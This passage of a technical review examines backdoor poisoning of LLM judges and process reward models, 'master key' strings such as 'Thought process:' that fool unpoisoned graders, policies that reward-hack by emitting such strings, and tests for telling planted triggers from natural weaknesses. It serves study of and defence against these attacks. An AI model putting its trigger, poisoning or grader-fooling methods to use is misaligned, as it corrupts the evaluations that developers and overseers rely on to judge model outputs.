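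Differences between training runs may account for part of it. Tong and colleagues state that they averaged the main results over three random seeds, but every published share corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 80, as it would in a single run. The unpoisoned judge's average for the stylistic trigger also varies from 1.55 to 2.38 between access levels, although the attacker's access should not affect an unpoisoned judge. Such noise is far too small to explain the jump to 4.90, but the triggers could rank differently in another run.

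In the most quoted result, a one-token trigger in 1% of the training data tripled the attacker's score. This experiment also assumed full access. The main text gives a rise from 1.4 to 4.6, but the detailed results in the appendix show 2.03 to 4.54, slightly more than double. The appendix also shows that the poisoned judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers fell from 45% to 22.5%, close to the 20% expected from random grading, so a routine quality check might have rejected this judge. Agreement was 45% with 10% poisoning and 27.5% with 20%, so the damage did not grow steadily with the amount of poison. No experiment poisoned less than 1% of the data, or 1,000 examples, so the smallest amount that would work is unknown.

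The attack also worked on two other judges. With full access and a rare word in 10% of the data, the average grade reached 4.81 for a judge built on Qwen1.5-7B and 4.69 for one built on Llama-3-8B.

An attacker can use the same method to lower a rival's grades. When the annotator or full-access attacker gave the triggered examples a 1, the lowest grade, instead of the highest, the judge gave a 1 to 95% to 100% of the rival's answers. Before poisoning, it had already given a 1 to 64% to 81% of them, so the attack raised that share by only 15 to 33 percentage points.

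### Triggers in the instruction and the rubric

Most of these experiments put the trigger in the response. Tong and colleagues also put a rare-word trigger in the instruction and in the rubric, in the setting where the attacker has full access. The average grade rose from about 1.5 to 3.81 with the trigger in the instruction and to 4.44 with it in the rubric, compared with 4.90 with it in the response. They did not test a trigger in the reference answer.

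A trigger in the rubric could have the widest effect, because an evaluation often uses one rubric for every answer. The trigger would raise every grade, and a tester who compared only the answers would find nothing unusual in them.

Attackers can also manipulate rubrics without any poisoning. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review by Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), describes an attack by Ding and colleagues that changes only the rubric's wording. It reduced judges' accuracy by up to 9.5% on helpfulness and 27.9% on harmlessness, although the judges still did well on the benchmarks used to validate the rubric. Independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics higher than the originals. This attack has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor, but it could lead to the same complaints about unexplained grades. An assessor should therefore compare the rubric in use with an earlier, trusted version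 before suspecting the judge.

The review selected 45 studies from 863. Only one of them, by Tong and colleagues, involves planting a backdoor in a judge's weights, so the numbers in this area come from one set of experiments.

### Judges that choose, filter or rank

Judges that choose between two answers were harder to poison without visible damage. Tong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Preference-Collection, a similar dataset of comparisons, and measured how often the judge preferred the attacker's model to Gemma-9b-it, a stronger model from Google. When the attacker had full access and used the rare word as the trigger, this share rose from 22.5% to 95%. In the other eight combinations of access and trigger, the share ended between 6% and 31%, and in seven of them it was lower than before poisoning.

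The unpoisoned judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 76% to 79% of clean comparisons. After poisoning, agreement fell to between 42% and 65%. In the one clearly successful attack it was 54%, little better than chance. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models kept almost all of their clean accuracy. The judge results show that an attacker can control a pairwise judge, but not that the poisoned judge would still pass an ordinary accuracy test.

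Tong and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the data for Llama-3.1-1B-Guard, a toxicity judge that decides whether a prompt is safe. After poisoning, the judge labeled 82.87% of triggered toxic prompts safe, according to the results table. The share was 45.03% before poisoning, so the backdoor added about 38 percentage points. Accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 92.7%. The paper reports the share after poisoning inconsistently, as 89% in the abstract and as both 83.9% and 82.9% in the body, but the table supports 82.9%.

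An unpoisoned filter can miss 45% of toxic prompts and still have 92.7% accuracy if toxic prompts make up no more than about a sixth of the clean test set, or if the trigger word itself confuses the filter. Testers should therefore measure the share of toxic prompts missed, with and without the trigger, instead of relying on overall accuracy.

The document-ranking judge decides which passages a search system should show first. Tong and colleagues added one token to 20,000 of 200,000 training passages. On 6,980 test queries, the poisoned model ranked the attacker's document first 96.9% of the time, compared with 0.7% in the clean condition. The model was BERT, a small language model that outputs a relevance score and writes no verdict, so the result is better evidence about ordinary scoring models than about judges that write verdicts.

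### What a top grade proves

A single grade of 5 on an answer that contains a suspected trigger is weak evidence of a backdoor. Tong and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of answers that receive the grade the attacker wants, but unpoisoned judges also give that grade. In one of the stylistic conditions, the unpoisoned judge gave 14% of answers a 5, and the share could be much higher for answers from a strong model. If an unpoisoned judge would give 60% of a model's answers a 5 and a backdoored judge 95%, the backdoored judge is only about 1.6 times as likely to give any one answer a 5.

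As with other reward models, the tester should compare results with and without the suspected trigger and use a second judge as a control. The test answers should score 1 or 2 without the trigger, because a 5 can't rise any further. The control also helps rule out a master key, a trivial response that judges wrongly accept even though nobody planted that weakness.

The written feedback might provide additional evidence of the backdoor if it criticizes an answer that then receives a 5. Tong and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B to flag verdicts whose feedback contradicted the grade. It flagged 78% of the verdicts on answers without a trigger, compared with 26% of those on answers with the rare word, 66% with the stylistic trigger and 43% with the syntactic one. They conclude that the method cannot detect the backdoor.

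The published prompt gives reason to doubt that conclusion. Its instructions are to answer "yes" if the feedback contradicts the grade, but the first four worked examples answer "yes" where the two agree and "no" where they conflict. If the model followed the examples, its flags were reversed, and the method actually caught 74% of the rare-word cases with a false alarm rate of 22.5%. Someone would have to repeat the test with a corrected prompt to find out.

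### How a process reward model scores a solution

A process reward model reads a problem and a solution up to some step, and scores that step. Some models output the score directly, while others write their judgment as text. For example, the judges in *ScalePRM* (2025) mark each step correct or incorrect, then give a verdict on the final answer. One version also writes its reasons before each mark. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), the score is the probability that the model assigns to a marker meaning "no error".

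The meaning of a step score depends on where the training labels came from. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) compares labels from human annotators, from a language model that checks each step, and from Monte Carlo estimation. In Monte Carlo estimation, a language model completes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the known final answer. Human annotators judge whether the step itself is right, while Monte Carlo estimation tests whether the solution can still succeed, which is possible even after a mistake.

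Developers combine the step scores into one number to choose between whole solutions. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines three common rules: take the last score, the lowest score or the average. A fourth rule is to multiply the scores. According to Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, the last score works best for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, because each score is already a forecast for the whole solution. They say the lowest score and the product suit models trained on human labels or a language model's checks.

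### What one inflated step does

Suppose a four-step solution has an error in its third step, and its steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7. A correct rival solution scores 0.8 on every step, so its combined score is 0.8 under the last-step, minimum and average rules and 0.41 under the product rule. The table shows the faulty solution's combined score if a trigger raises one of its steps to 1.0 and leaves the others unchanged. Scores in bold are higher than the rival's.

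| Step raised to 1.0 | Last step | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| First | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Third (faulty) | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.50** | **0.85** |
| Last | **1.00** | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

Under the last-step rule, the trigger can succeed by raising only the final step's score. Under the minimum rule, it must raise the faulty step's score, and in this example even that isn't enough, because the next-lowest score is still below 0.8.

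The minimum rule is more vulnerable to a trigger that lowers scores. If one of the correct solution's first three steps drops from 0.8 to 0.1, the solution's minimum falls to 0.1, its product to 0.05 and its average to 0.63. The faulty solution then wins under all three rules, even though its own scores have not changed. Only the last-step rule still picks the correct solution.

In practice, step scores are not independent, because the model scores each step based on that step and everything before it. A trigger in the first step could therefore raise every later score, including the faulty step's, and defeat the minimum rule as well. A trigger placed after the faulty step can't change that step's score.

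With some models, scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step often gives the same result as scoring it by its last step. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues scored solutions with several open process reward models, four of the models gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of cases. In those cases, a trigger that raises the final step's score also raises the minimum, up to the next-lowest score.

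Ordinary tests may give a developer little reason to prefer one rule for combining step scores over another. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the best of eight solutions was chosen by either the last step's score or the product of all the step scores, and the two rules' average accuracies differed by less than one percentage point for the three language models whose results it lists. Rules that perform equally well on clean solutions can perform very differently when a trigger is present.

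### Stress tests without a planted trigger

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested how far open process reward models can be misled. They did not poison any training data, so the weaknesses they found were not planted. They used the last step's score for two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the lowest step score for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

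They first edited solutions with GPT-4o and measured how the score changed. Rewording, padding, shortening or reordering the text within a step changed the average score by at most 0.04. Edits that broke the logic had larger but uneven effects. When the numbers in the problem no longer matched those in the solution, the score fell by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork-7B. Inserting an unfounded assumption into the reasoning lowered the score by 0.78 for Qwen but only 0.15 for Skywork. The paper reports inconsistent results for solutions paired with the wrong problem. Its text describes a typical drop of about 0.8 for Skywork and almost none for Qwen, but its table gives average drops of 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen.

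The next test used the models' gradients to search for token strings that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The strings were then added to eight flawed solutions to 2025 problems.

| Process reward model | 2025 score without the string | With 50 tokens | With 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
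| Skywork, 7B | 0.320 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.287 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the minimum rule protected Qwen, because raising one step's score pushed others down. The experiment can't establish this, because the larger Skywork model also resisted even though it used the last score, and Qwen differs from both Skywork models in its training as well as its rule. The search on Qwen also ended with a string that lowered the score on the search's own training solutions from 0.658 to 0.437, so it failed to find an effective string, but one may still exist.

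Finally, they trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME problems, using GRPO with the process reward model's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so the lowest step score in the response was perfect.

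Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork policy had learned by rewording its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, while the untrained policy had scored 0.246, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain. Accuracy might have stayed low under a sound reward too, because AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size, but a sound reward would not have risen to 0.8 while the answers stayed wrong.

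Longer solutions can exploit the average rule. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, derive the effect of adding m redundant steps to a solution of k steps:

change in score = m / (k + m) · (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps)

If a four-step solution averages 0.65, adding two restatements that each score 0.95 raises the average to 0.75. Adding steps cannot raise the minimum score unless it changes the scores of the existing steps. Shihab and colleagues tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions and counted how often redundant steps raised the score by more than 10%. This happened in 48% of solutions for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 39% for a DeepSeek model, 22% for Math-Shepherd, 12% for Skywork and 2% for a model from RLHFlow, whose original scores had little to do with correctness. For Math-Shepherd and Skywork, reordering steps had a larger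 effect than adding them, raising the score by more than 10% in 33% and 30% of solutions.

Reinforcement learning often adds up the step rewards, so a policy can raise its total by repeating whatever scores well. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with summed rewards collapsed almost immediately, because policies learned to write high-scoring preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. Training on the lowest step reward instead was stable enough to match the results of training on checked answers, though the policies sometimes shrank their responses to one step or none. If a planted trigger added 0.5 to the reward for each step that contained it, a policy could gain 5 points from ten such steps when rewards are summed. Repeating the trigger would gain nothing under the minimum unless it also raised the lowest-scoring step.

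These studies establish that a policy will exploit a process reward model's weaknesses, and that the combining rule affects which weaknesses raise its reward. They don't show how many poisoned step labels a backdoor would require. The poisoning rate would also need a careful definition. If each solution has ten steps and an attacker changes one label in 1% of solutions, the rate is 1% when counted by solution but 0.1% when counted by label.

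### Checks for a judge

To test an ordinary reward model, a tester inserts a suspected trigger into the prompt and the responses. With a judge, the tester must also insert it into the rubric and the reference answer, one at a time, with everything else unchanged. The reference answer deserves particular attention because it has no published results. If the judge gives grades, the tester should check the grade of a single answer as well as the difference between two, since a trigger in the instruction or rubric can raise both grades equally and leave the difference unchanged.

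If the tester can see the judge's token probabilities, they should compare the probability of each grade with and without the trigger, to catch shifts too small to change the final grade. Otherwise, they can estimate these probabilities by sampling the judge's grade repeatedly. If the judge chooses between two answers, the tester should run every pair in both orders, because such judges can favor an answer for its position, as Al Masoud and colleagues note.

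In a further test, the tester takes the feedback the judge wrote for the answer without the trigger, places it after the answer with the trigger, and has the judge add only the grade. If the grade still jumps, the trigger acts on the grade directly. If it stays low, the trigger works by changing the feedback, and a monitor that reads only the feedback would see only praise.

### Checks for a process reward model

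A trigger that doesn't change the combined score under one rule may change it under another, so the tester should record every step's score and calculate the combined score under each rule. The best test solutions each contain one error in a known place. The tester can try the suspected trigger in the problem, before the error, in the faulty step, after it and in the final step. The test should also include correct solutions, because they would reveal a trigger that lowers scores.

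If the model reads from left to right, the scores of steps before the trigger should not change, so they serve as a control that needs no extra test. A change in them suggests that the edit altered how the software splits the solution into steps. When the trigger is a separate step, the tester should also score a version with a neutral step of the same length in its place, since an extra step can change the average even without a backdoor.

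Like a top grade from a judge, a high score for a faulty step is not conclusive evidence of a backdoor. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues gave open process reward models solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Math-Shepherd located the error in 14% of them and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM in 54%. A tester should therefore start with errors that the suspect model catches without the trigger, then count how many it misses when the trigger is added.

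## Strings that fool judges although nobody planted them

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that unpoisoned judges accept some meaningless strings as correct answers, and named these strings "master keys". An assessor who finds a string with an undeserved high score therefore has to work out whether someone planted it.

### A policy that stopped answering

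Zhao and colleagues found the problem while training a Qwen2.5-7B policy on 30,000 questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received each question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and output YES or NO. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. On 5,000 new questions, the trained policy wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time and similar openings in nearly all other cases. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

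The researchers then assembled ten strings to test other judges. Four are a single space, a period, a comma and a colon. Three are the English openings "Thought process:", "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The other three are Chinese, Japanese and Spanish counterparts of "Solution".

Each string replaced the whole response to problems from five test sets. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems, MATH has 5,000 high-school problems, and AIME has 933 competition problems. Multi-subject RLVR (6,000 questions) and a sample of NaturalReasoning (5,000) cover many subjects. None of the strings answers a problem, so every YES is a false positive. For each judge, the table gives the share of problems on which it accepted a string, averaged over all strings and test sets, and the highest rate for any one string on any one set.

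| Judge | Average | Highest | String and test set with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank, AIME |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | Blank, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
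| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | Blank, NaturalReasoning |

Other developers trained Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM specifically to check answers, but that training did not always help. General-Verifier accepted a single blank space on 66.8% of MATH problems but a period on only 1.3%, so a tester who had tried only the period would have missed the weakness. For GPT-4o, the paper's text gives acceptance rates of up to 35% for punctuation such as a colon, but its results table gives 35.9% for the blank space on GSM8K and at most 24.4% for the colon.

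### Training a judge to reject them

To build a resistant judge, Zhao and colleagues started from a set of 160,000 graded responses. They sampled 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which typically restates the task without solving anything. They labeled each sentence NO, added these examples to the original data, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set. None of the ten master keys appeared in the added examples.

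The smaller of these judges, Master-RM-7B, accepted master keys on 0.1% of problems on average and 2.9% at worst. The 32-billion-parameter version accepted them on 0.8% on average and 5.4% at worst. Master-RM-7B agreed with human graders almost exactly as well as Multi-sub RM did, so it had not learned to reject everything.

The 20,000 added sentences account for only part of the drop from the original model's average of 12.6%. Multi-sub RM was trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same 160,000 examples, without the added sentences, and its average was only 1.1%. Most of the drop therefore came from ordinary training on verdicts, or from the different prompt that these judges use.

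The near-zero rates also apply only to the ten strings tested. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tried a large pool of newly found strings on Master-RM. At least one of them worked on 2% to 10% of problems, depending on the test set. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of such errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) add that Zhao and colleagues tested their defense only on fixed responses, not as the reward for a policy in training.

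Li and colleagues hardened a judge by fine-tuning Qwen3-30B on a mixture of right answers, wrong answers and strings that had fooled similar models. To test it in training, they used the original and the hardened judge to train a small policy on MATH problems, ten times each. Five runs with the original judge and none with the hardened judge collapsed, meaning that the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of the run's 8,000 responses.

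Variety among the training strings mattered more than how often they had fooled the judge. When Li and colleagues trained Omni-Judge to resist ten strings of different kinds, it accepted unfamiliar strings on 4% of problems. When they used the ten strings that had fooled it most often, it accepted unfamiliar strings on 98%. Each figure comes from one training run.

### Why a judge accepts an empty answer

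Zhao and colleagues conjecture that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own result instead of with the response. They suspected this because Claude 4 occasionally did so in its outputs. They tested the idea indirectly by removing the question from the prompt, which leaves the judge nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, however, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and the conjecture cannot explain the acceptances that remained.

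The rates for easy and hard problems give a rough check of the same idea. A judge that compares the reference with its own solution should accept more master keys on problems it can solve. GPT-4o fits this prediction, averaging 21.5% on the easier GSM8K and 3.6% on the harder AIME. Claude 4, whose outputs prompted the conjecture, shows the opposite pattern, with 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME.

There is better evidence that judges rely on their own knowledge in general. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade strictly by the reference. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected responses that matched the altered reference. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The drop nearly disappeared when the altered reference agreed with what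 the judge believed.

That experiment used full answers, so it is only indirect evidence about master keys. It also limits the conjecture, because GPT-4o, when given the original references, correctly rejected nearly all wrong answers, which a judge that ignored the response would have accepted. If judges do substitute their own solution, they probably do so mainly when the response contains no answer to compare.

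In another training run with General-Verifier as the reward, Li and colleagues observed the policy learning to write solutions that stopped before the answer. General-Verifier supplied an answer of its own in its written assessment and then approved it. All five runs collapsed this way.

Other strings work because they resemble the markers and labels that divide the judge's prompt into parts. When Li and colleagues removed every string containing such markers, labels or verdict words, Omni-Judge's rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Qwen3-30B's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words fooled it too. Li and colleagues also found that successful strings tend to shift the judge's internal state in a similar direction, away from "No", but this doesn't explain why the strings work.

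Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict does not reliably protect it from these strings. Zhao and colleagues tried this together with a majority vote over five verdicts. The average rate at which the strings fooled the judge fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Rates on newer judges

Li and colleagues retested the ten master keys on six open models, including members of the Qwen3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 families. They counted a model as fooled on a problem if any of the ten strings worked, which gives higher figures than testing one string at a time. On average, the six models were fooled on 54% to 72% of the problems in three test sets and 97% of those in GSM8K.

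Their results for specialized judges contradict the earlier ones. They report a rate of 0.00% for all ten strings together on General-Verifier with MATH problems, where Zhao and colleagues had found 66.8% for the blank string alone. The most likely cause is a difference in the prompt or in how the researchers extracted the verdict.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin report the newest measurements in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026). They tried fourteen strings on 471 mathematics problems. The three judges in the table received the same prompt, which left out the question and told them to reject nonsensical answers.

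| Judge | "Thought process:" | A single opening brace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, released in 2024 | 86% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026 | 3.2% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026 | 1.5% | 0% |

Qwen3.8-27B accepted only one other string, on 0.4% of problems. The latest open judges can therefore be close to immune, but Qwen3.6-35B's result with the brace shows that not all of them are. xVerify, a specialized judge with only half a billion parameters, accepted none of the fourteen strings on more than 0.4% of problems.

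How often a judge is fooled depends almost as much on the prompt as on the model. Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems here, but on 24% of MATH problems with Zhao and colleagues' prompt and 12% when they removed the question. A published rate therefore applies only to the combination of judge and prompt that was tested. Neither follow-up tested closed models, so the figures for GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 date from 2025 and can't be assumed to hold for their successors.

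### Which strings a policy stumbles on

A policy can learn to use a weak string only if it sometimes writes that string and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses that consist of the string × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a string that makes up 4% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about six undeserved rewards per step, which is an exposure of about 6. To vary exposure, the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to write the fourteen strings at different rates, then ran GRPO with seven judges. A string took over in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first to do so was always the one with the highest exposure, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those 12 runs. No string with an exposure below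 1.92 took over in the main runs. In three further runs, however, a string with a starting exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46 later replaced the first string to take over, which the judge accepted less often.

Every takeover happened on hard problems. Because GRPO compares responses within a group, a reward counts for more when it is rare. In a group of eight, the only accepted response gets an advantage of 2.5, while each of six accepted responses gets 0.5. On a hard problem, an empty response that passes may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. Blocking the string that took over delayed the problem by only 10 or 20 steps, and then a different string took over.

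On its own, this policy almost never wrote the strings. Only 19 of 174,760 responses resembled any of them, so the combined exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted them all. The policies trained by Zhao and colleagues and by Li and colleagues did find weak strings on their own, so the risk varies with the policy and the training settings. In the runs by Li and colleagues, 88% of the wrongly accepted responses were empty.

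The same calculation applies to a planted trigger in the response. Suppose a policy writes a rare trigger once in ten million responses and the judge always accepts it. At 256 responses per step, the exposure is 0.0000256, about 75,000 times below the lowest level at which a string took over in the main runs. A trigger made of common words would have higher exposure. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately built false positives into a verifier and found that the damage depended mainly on how often the untrained policy already showed the rewarded behavior and how well that behavior agreed with the true goal. Gupta and Joshi report that in an experiment of this kind on arithmetic tasks, rewarding responses for the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, while rewarding the opening "Certainly" left it stuck at 64.3%.

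### Master keys and planted triggers compared

| | Master key | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A side effect of the judge's training or prompt | Someone altered the training data |
| Secrecy | Researchers publish lists, and anyone can look for more | Known only to the attacker until someone finds it |
| Size of the effect | From 0% to 95% of problems, depending on judge and prompt | Also varies widely, up to top grades for 94% of answers in Tong and colleagues' experiments |
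| Unrelated models | Often works across model families | Should work only on models trained on the poisoned data, unless the string was already a master key |
| Discovery by a policy | Likely if the policy already writes the string now and then | Very unlikely for a rare string, possible for a common phrase |

Planted triggers and strings that nobody planted have almost completely overlapping ranges of effect size, so a tester cannot tell from a high rate which kind of string they have found. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, seven of the ten existing judges accepted some master key on more than half of the problems in at least one test set. Suppose that 70% of clean judges fail a test made of well-known strings. Backdoored judges would fail at the same rate for the same reasons, plus a little more often because the list might include the secret trigger. If the chance of that is 1%, they fail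 70.3% of the time. An assessor who gave a backdoor a 1% chance before the test should still put it at about 1% after seeing the judge fail.

Qwen3.6-35B's response to the brace looks even more like a backdoor. The judge accepts that string on 85% of problems and accepts almost no others, while Qwen3.8-27B, from the same developer, never accepts it. But nothing suggests that anyone planted it, and two older judges also accept the brace on more than 60% of problems.

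### Evidence that someone planted the string

The most direct test is to train new copies of the judge on data known to be clean, using the same starting model, recipe and prompt. If several copies reject the string, the original training data probably caused the weakness.

The starting model is a poor substitute for these copies, because fine-tuning without poisoned data can also create a weakness. Lyu and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Verifier, a judge trained to check mathematics, with its starting model. The judge accepted the brace on 63% of problems, while the starting model accepted it on 13%, although the judge was more accurate on real answers. The two received different prompts, which may account for part of the gap.

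An assessor with access to the training data can search it for the string and check the labels. Dozens of wrong answers that share a rare string and are all labeled "correct" would strongly suggest tampering, but an automated grader can produce the same pattern by accident. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that accepted "Thought Process:" in the collapsed training run, also labeled the 160,000 examples behind Multi-sub RM and Master-RM. A grader with such a weakness could pass it on to every judge trained on its labels. The assessor can test for this by rerunning the grader on the suspicious examples. If the grader gives the same false labels again, the assessor doesn't need to assume an attacker.

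Trying the string on unrelated judges takes much less work. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 91% of GSM8K problems, Llama 3 70B on 87%, o1 on 34% and GPT-4o on 21%. Four models from three developers are unlikely to share one poisoned dataset, so this pattern points to a natural weakness. If other judges reject the string, that tells the assessor less, because some natural weaknesses affect only one model. The assessor must also check that the judges are unrelated, since two judges trained on the same public dataset could share a planted trigger. Even judges from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

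Small changes in wording can make a master key much less effective. GPT-4o accepted "Solution" on 40.1% of GSM8K problems but "The solution" on only 7.6%. Other master keys still work when reworded. A variant of the step-by-step sentence passed on 50.0% of problems, compared with 53.6% for the original. Planted triggers also differ in how closely the input must match them, as in Lelle's classifiers, so a string's sensitivity to wording is weak evidence that someone planted it unless the other tests support that conclusion.

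No published study appears to have run these tests on a mix of judges with and without planted strings, so their combined error rate is unknown. The evidence for planting is strongest when clean copies and unrelated judges both reject the string, and the training data contains false labels that the original grader does not reproduce. Even then, a fault in the software that prepared the data could have produced those labels. Proving intent requires records of who supplied or changed the examples.

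### How much risk a planted trigger adds

Planted backdoors may seem to add little risk when judges already fail this badly without them, so a developer with limited time might fix the known weaknesses first. Half of Li and colleagues' MATH training runs with the original judge collapsed without any attacker. Someone who wants an undeserved grade can also try strings from a published list, which is easier than poisoning a dataset.

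The opposing argument is that a planted trigger is secret, that its author chooses what it does, and that tests built from known weak strings will miss it. Master-RM would have the same near-zero rates on the ten master keys if it also contained a secret trigger. A policy that has learned a master key is easy to notice because it stops answering questions, whereas a planted trigger can sit inside a full-length answer that looks normal. Natural weak strings are less effective in full-length answers. When Li and colleagues added their strings to complete but wrong solutions, Qwen and Gemma judges accepted at most 23% of them, although the same strings had fooled these judges on most problems when they replaced the whole response.

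Which argument is stronger depends on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B accepts two-thirds of empty answers, so a backdoor could hardly make it less reliable on such input. Qwen3.8-27B rejects nearly all of them, so a planted trigger could easily be its largest weakness. The case for looking for planted triggers therefore gets stronger as judges improve. The first argument also has little bearing on triggers in the prompt, because the evidence on master keys comes almost entirely from strings in the response and from judges that compare answers with a reference.

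Fixing the known weaknesses first is still sensible, partly because it makes a planted trigger easier to detect. A trigger can raise the acceptance rate by at most 9 percentage points if the judge already accepts meaningless strings on 91% of problems, but by up to 98.5 points if the judge accepts them on only 1.5%. The developer should keep an untouched copy of the original judge, because retraining might weaken a planted trigger without removing it. Nobody appears to have tested how this kind of retraining affects planted triggers.

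## Testing whether the trained policy inherits the backdoor

A policy trained on a backdoored reward model's scores may never acquire the backdoor, because it learns only from its own responses to the developer's prompts. A prompt-side trigger can transfer only if it appears in those prompts and the policy sometimes writes the kind of response the backdoor favors. A response-side trigger can transfer only if the policy sometimes writes the trigger. An assessor who finds a backdoor in a reward model therefore still has to test the policy.

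### The best policy and the policy that training finds

Written out in full, the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes the trigger in one response in a million, and the trigger adds 2 points to an otherwise ordinary response. If β is 0.1, the exponential multiplies the weight of these responses by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Under the best policy, responses with the trigger outnumber all others by about 485 to 1. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because moving from one in a million to near certainty costs 0.1 × ln(1,000,000), or 1.4 points, which is less than the bonus.

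During real training, the policy may never produce a response containing the trigger. In 100,000 responses, the expected number with the trigger is 0.1, and there is a 90% chance that none contains it, in which case the bonus never affects an update. A single response with the trigger would not change the policy much either, since PPO keeps each update small.

A larger penalty can rule out transfer even in theory. With β at 0.3, the same shift would incur a penalty of 4.1 points, which is more than the bonus, and the best policy would write the trigger in only about one in 1,270 responses.

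Training on the winners of best-of-N selection has a similar limit. If the policy writes the trigger in 1% of its responses, at least one of 32 sampled responses will contain it 27.5% of the time. Suppose the reward model always picks a response with the trigger when there is one, and the policy then learns to write the trigger as often as it appears in the selected responses. The policy's trigger rate rises from 1% to 27.5% after one round and to almost 100% after two. A policy that starts at one in a million reaches only about 3% after three rounds. Even that estimate is optimistic, because with 44,000 prompts the first round produces 1.4 million responses, of which one or two contain the trigger, and the policy would have to learn from that one or two among 44,000 training examples.

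When the trigger is in the prompt, the first thing to check is which prompts the developer uses to train the policy. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the reward model's training prompts for PPO, so the poisoned prompts appear again with the trigger attached. If the developer used fresh prompts, the trigger would be absent and the reward model would never reverse its scores during training. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* states that its own attack, which does not involve a poisoned reward model, also requires the trigger to be common enough in the training prompts for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behavior.

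### Transfer at 5% poisoning

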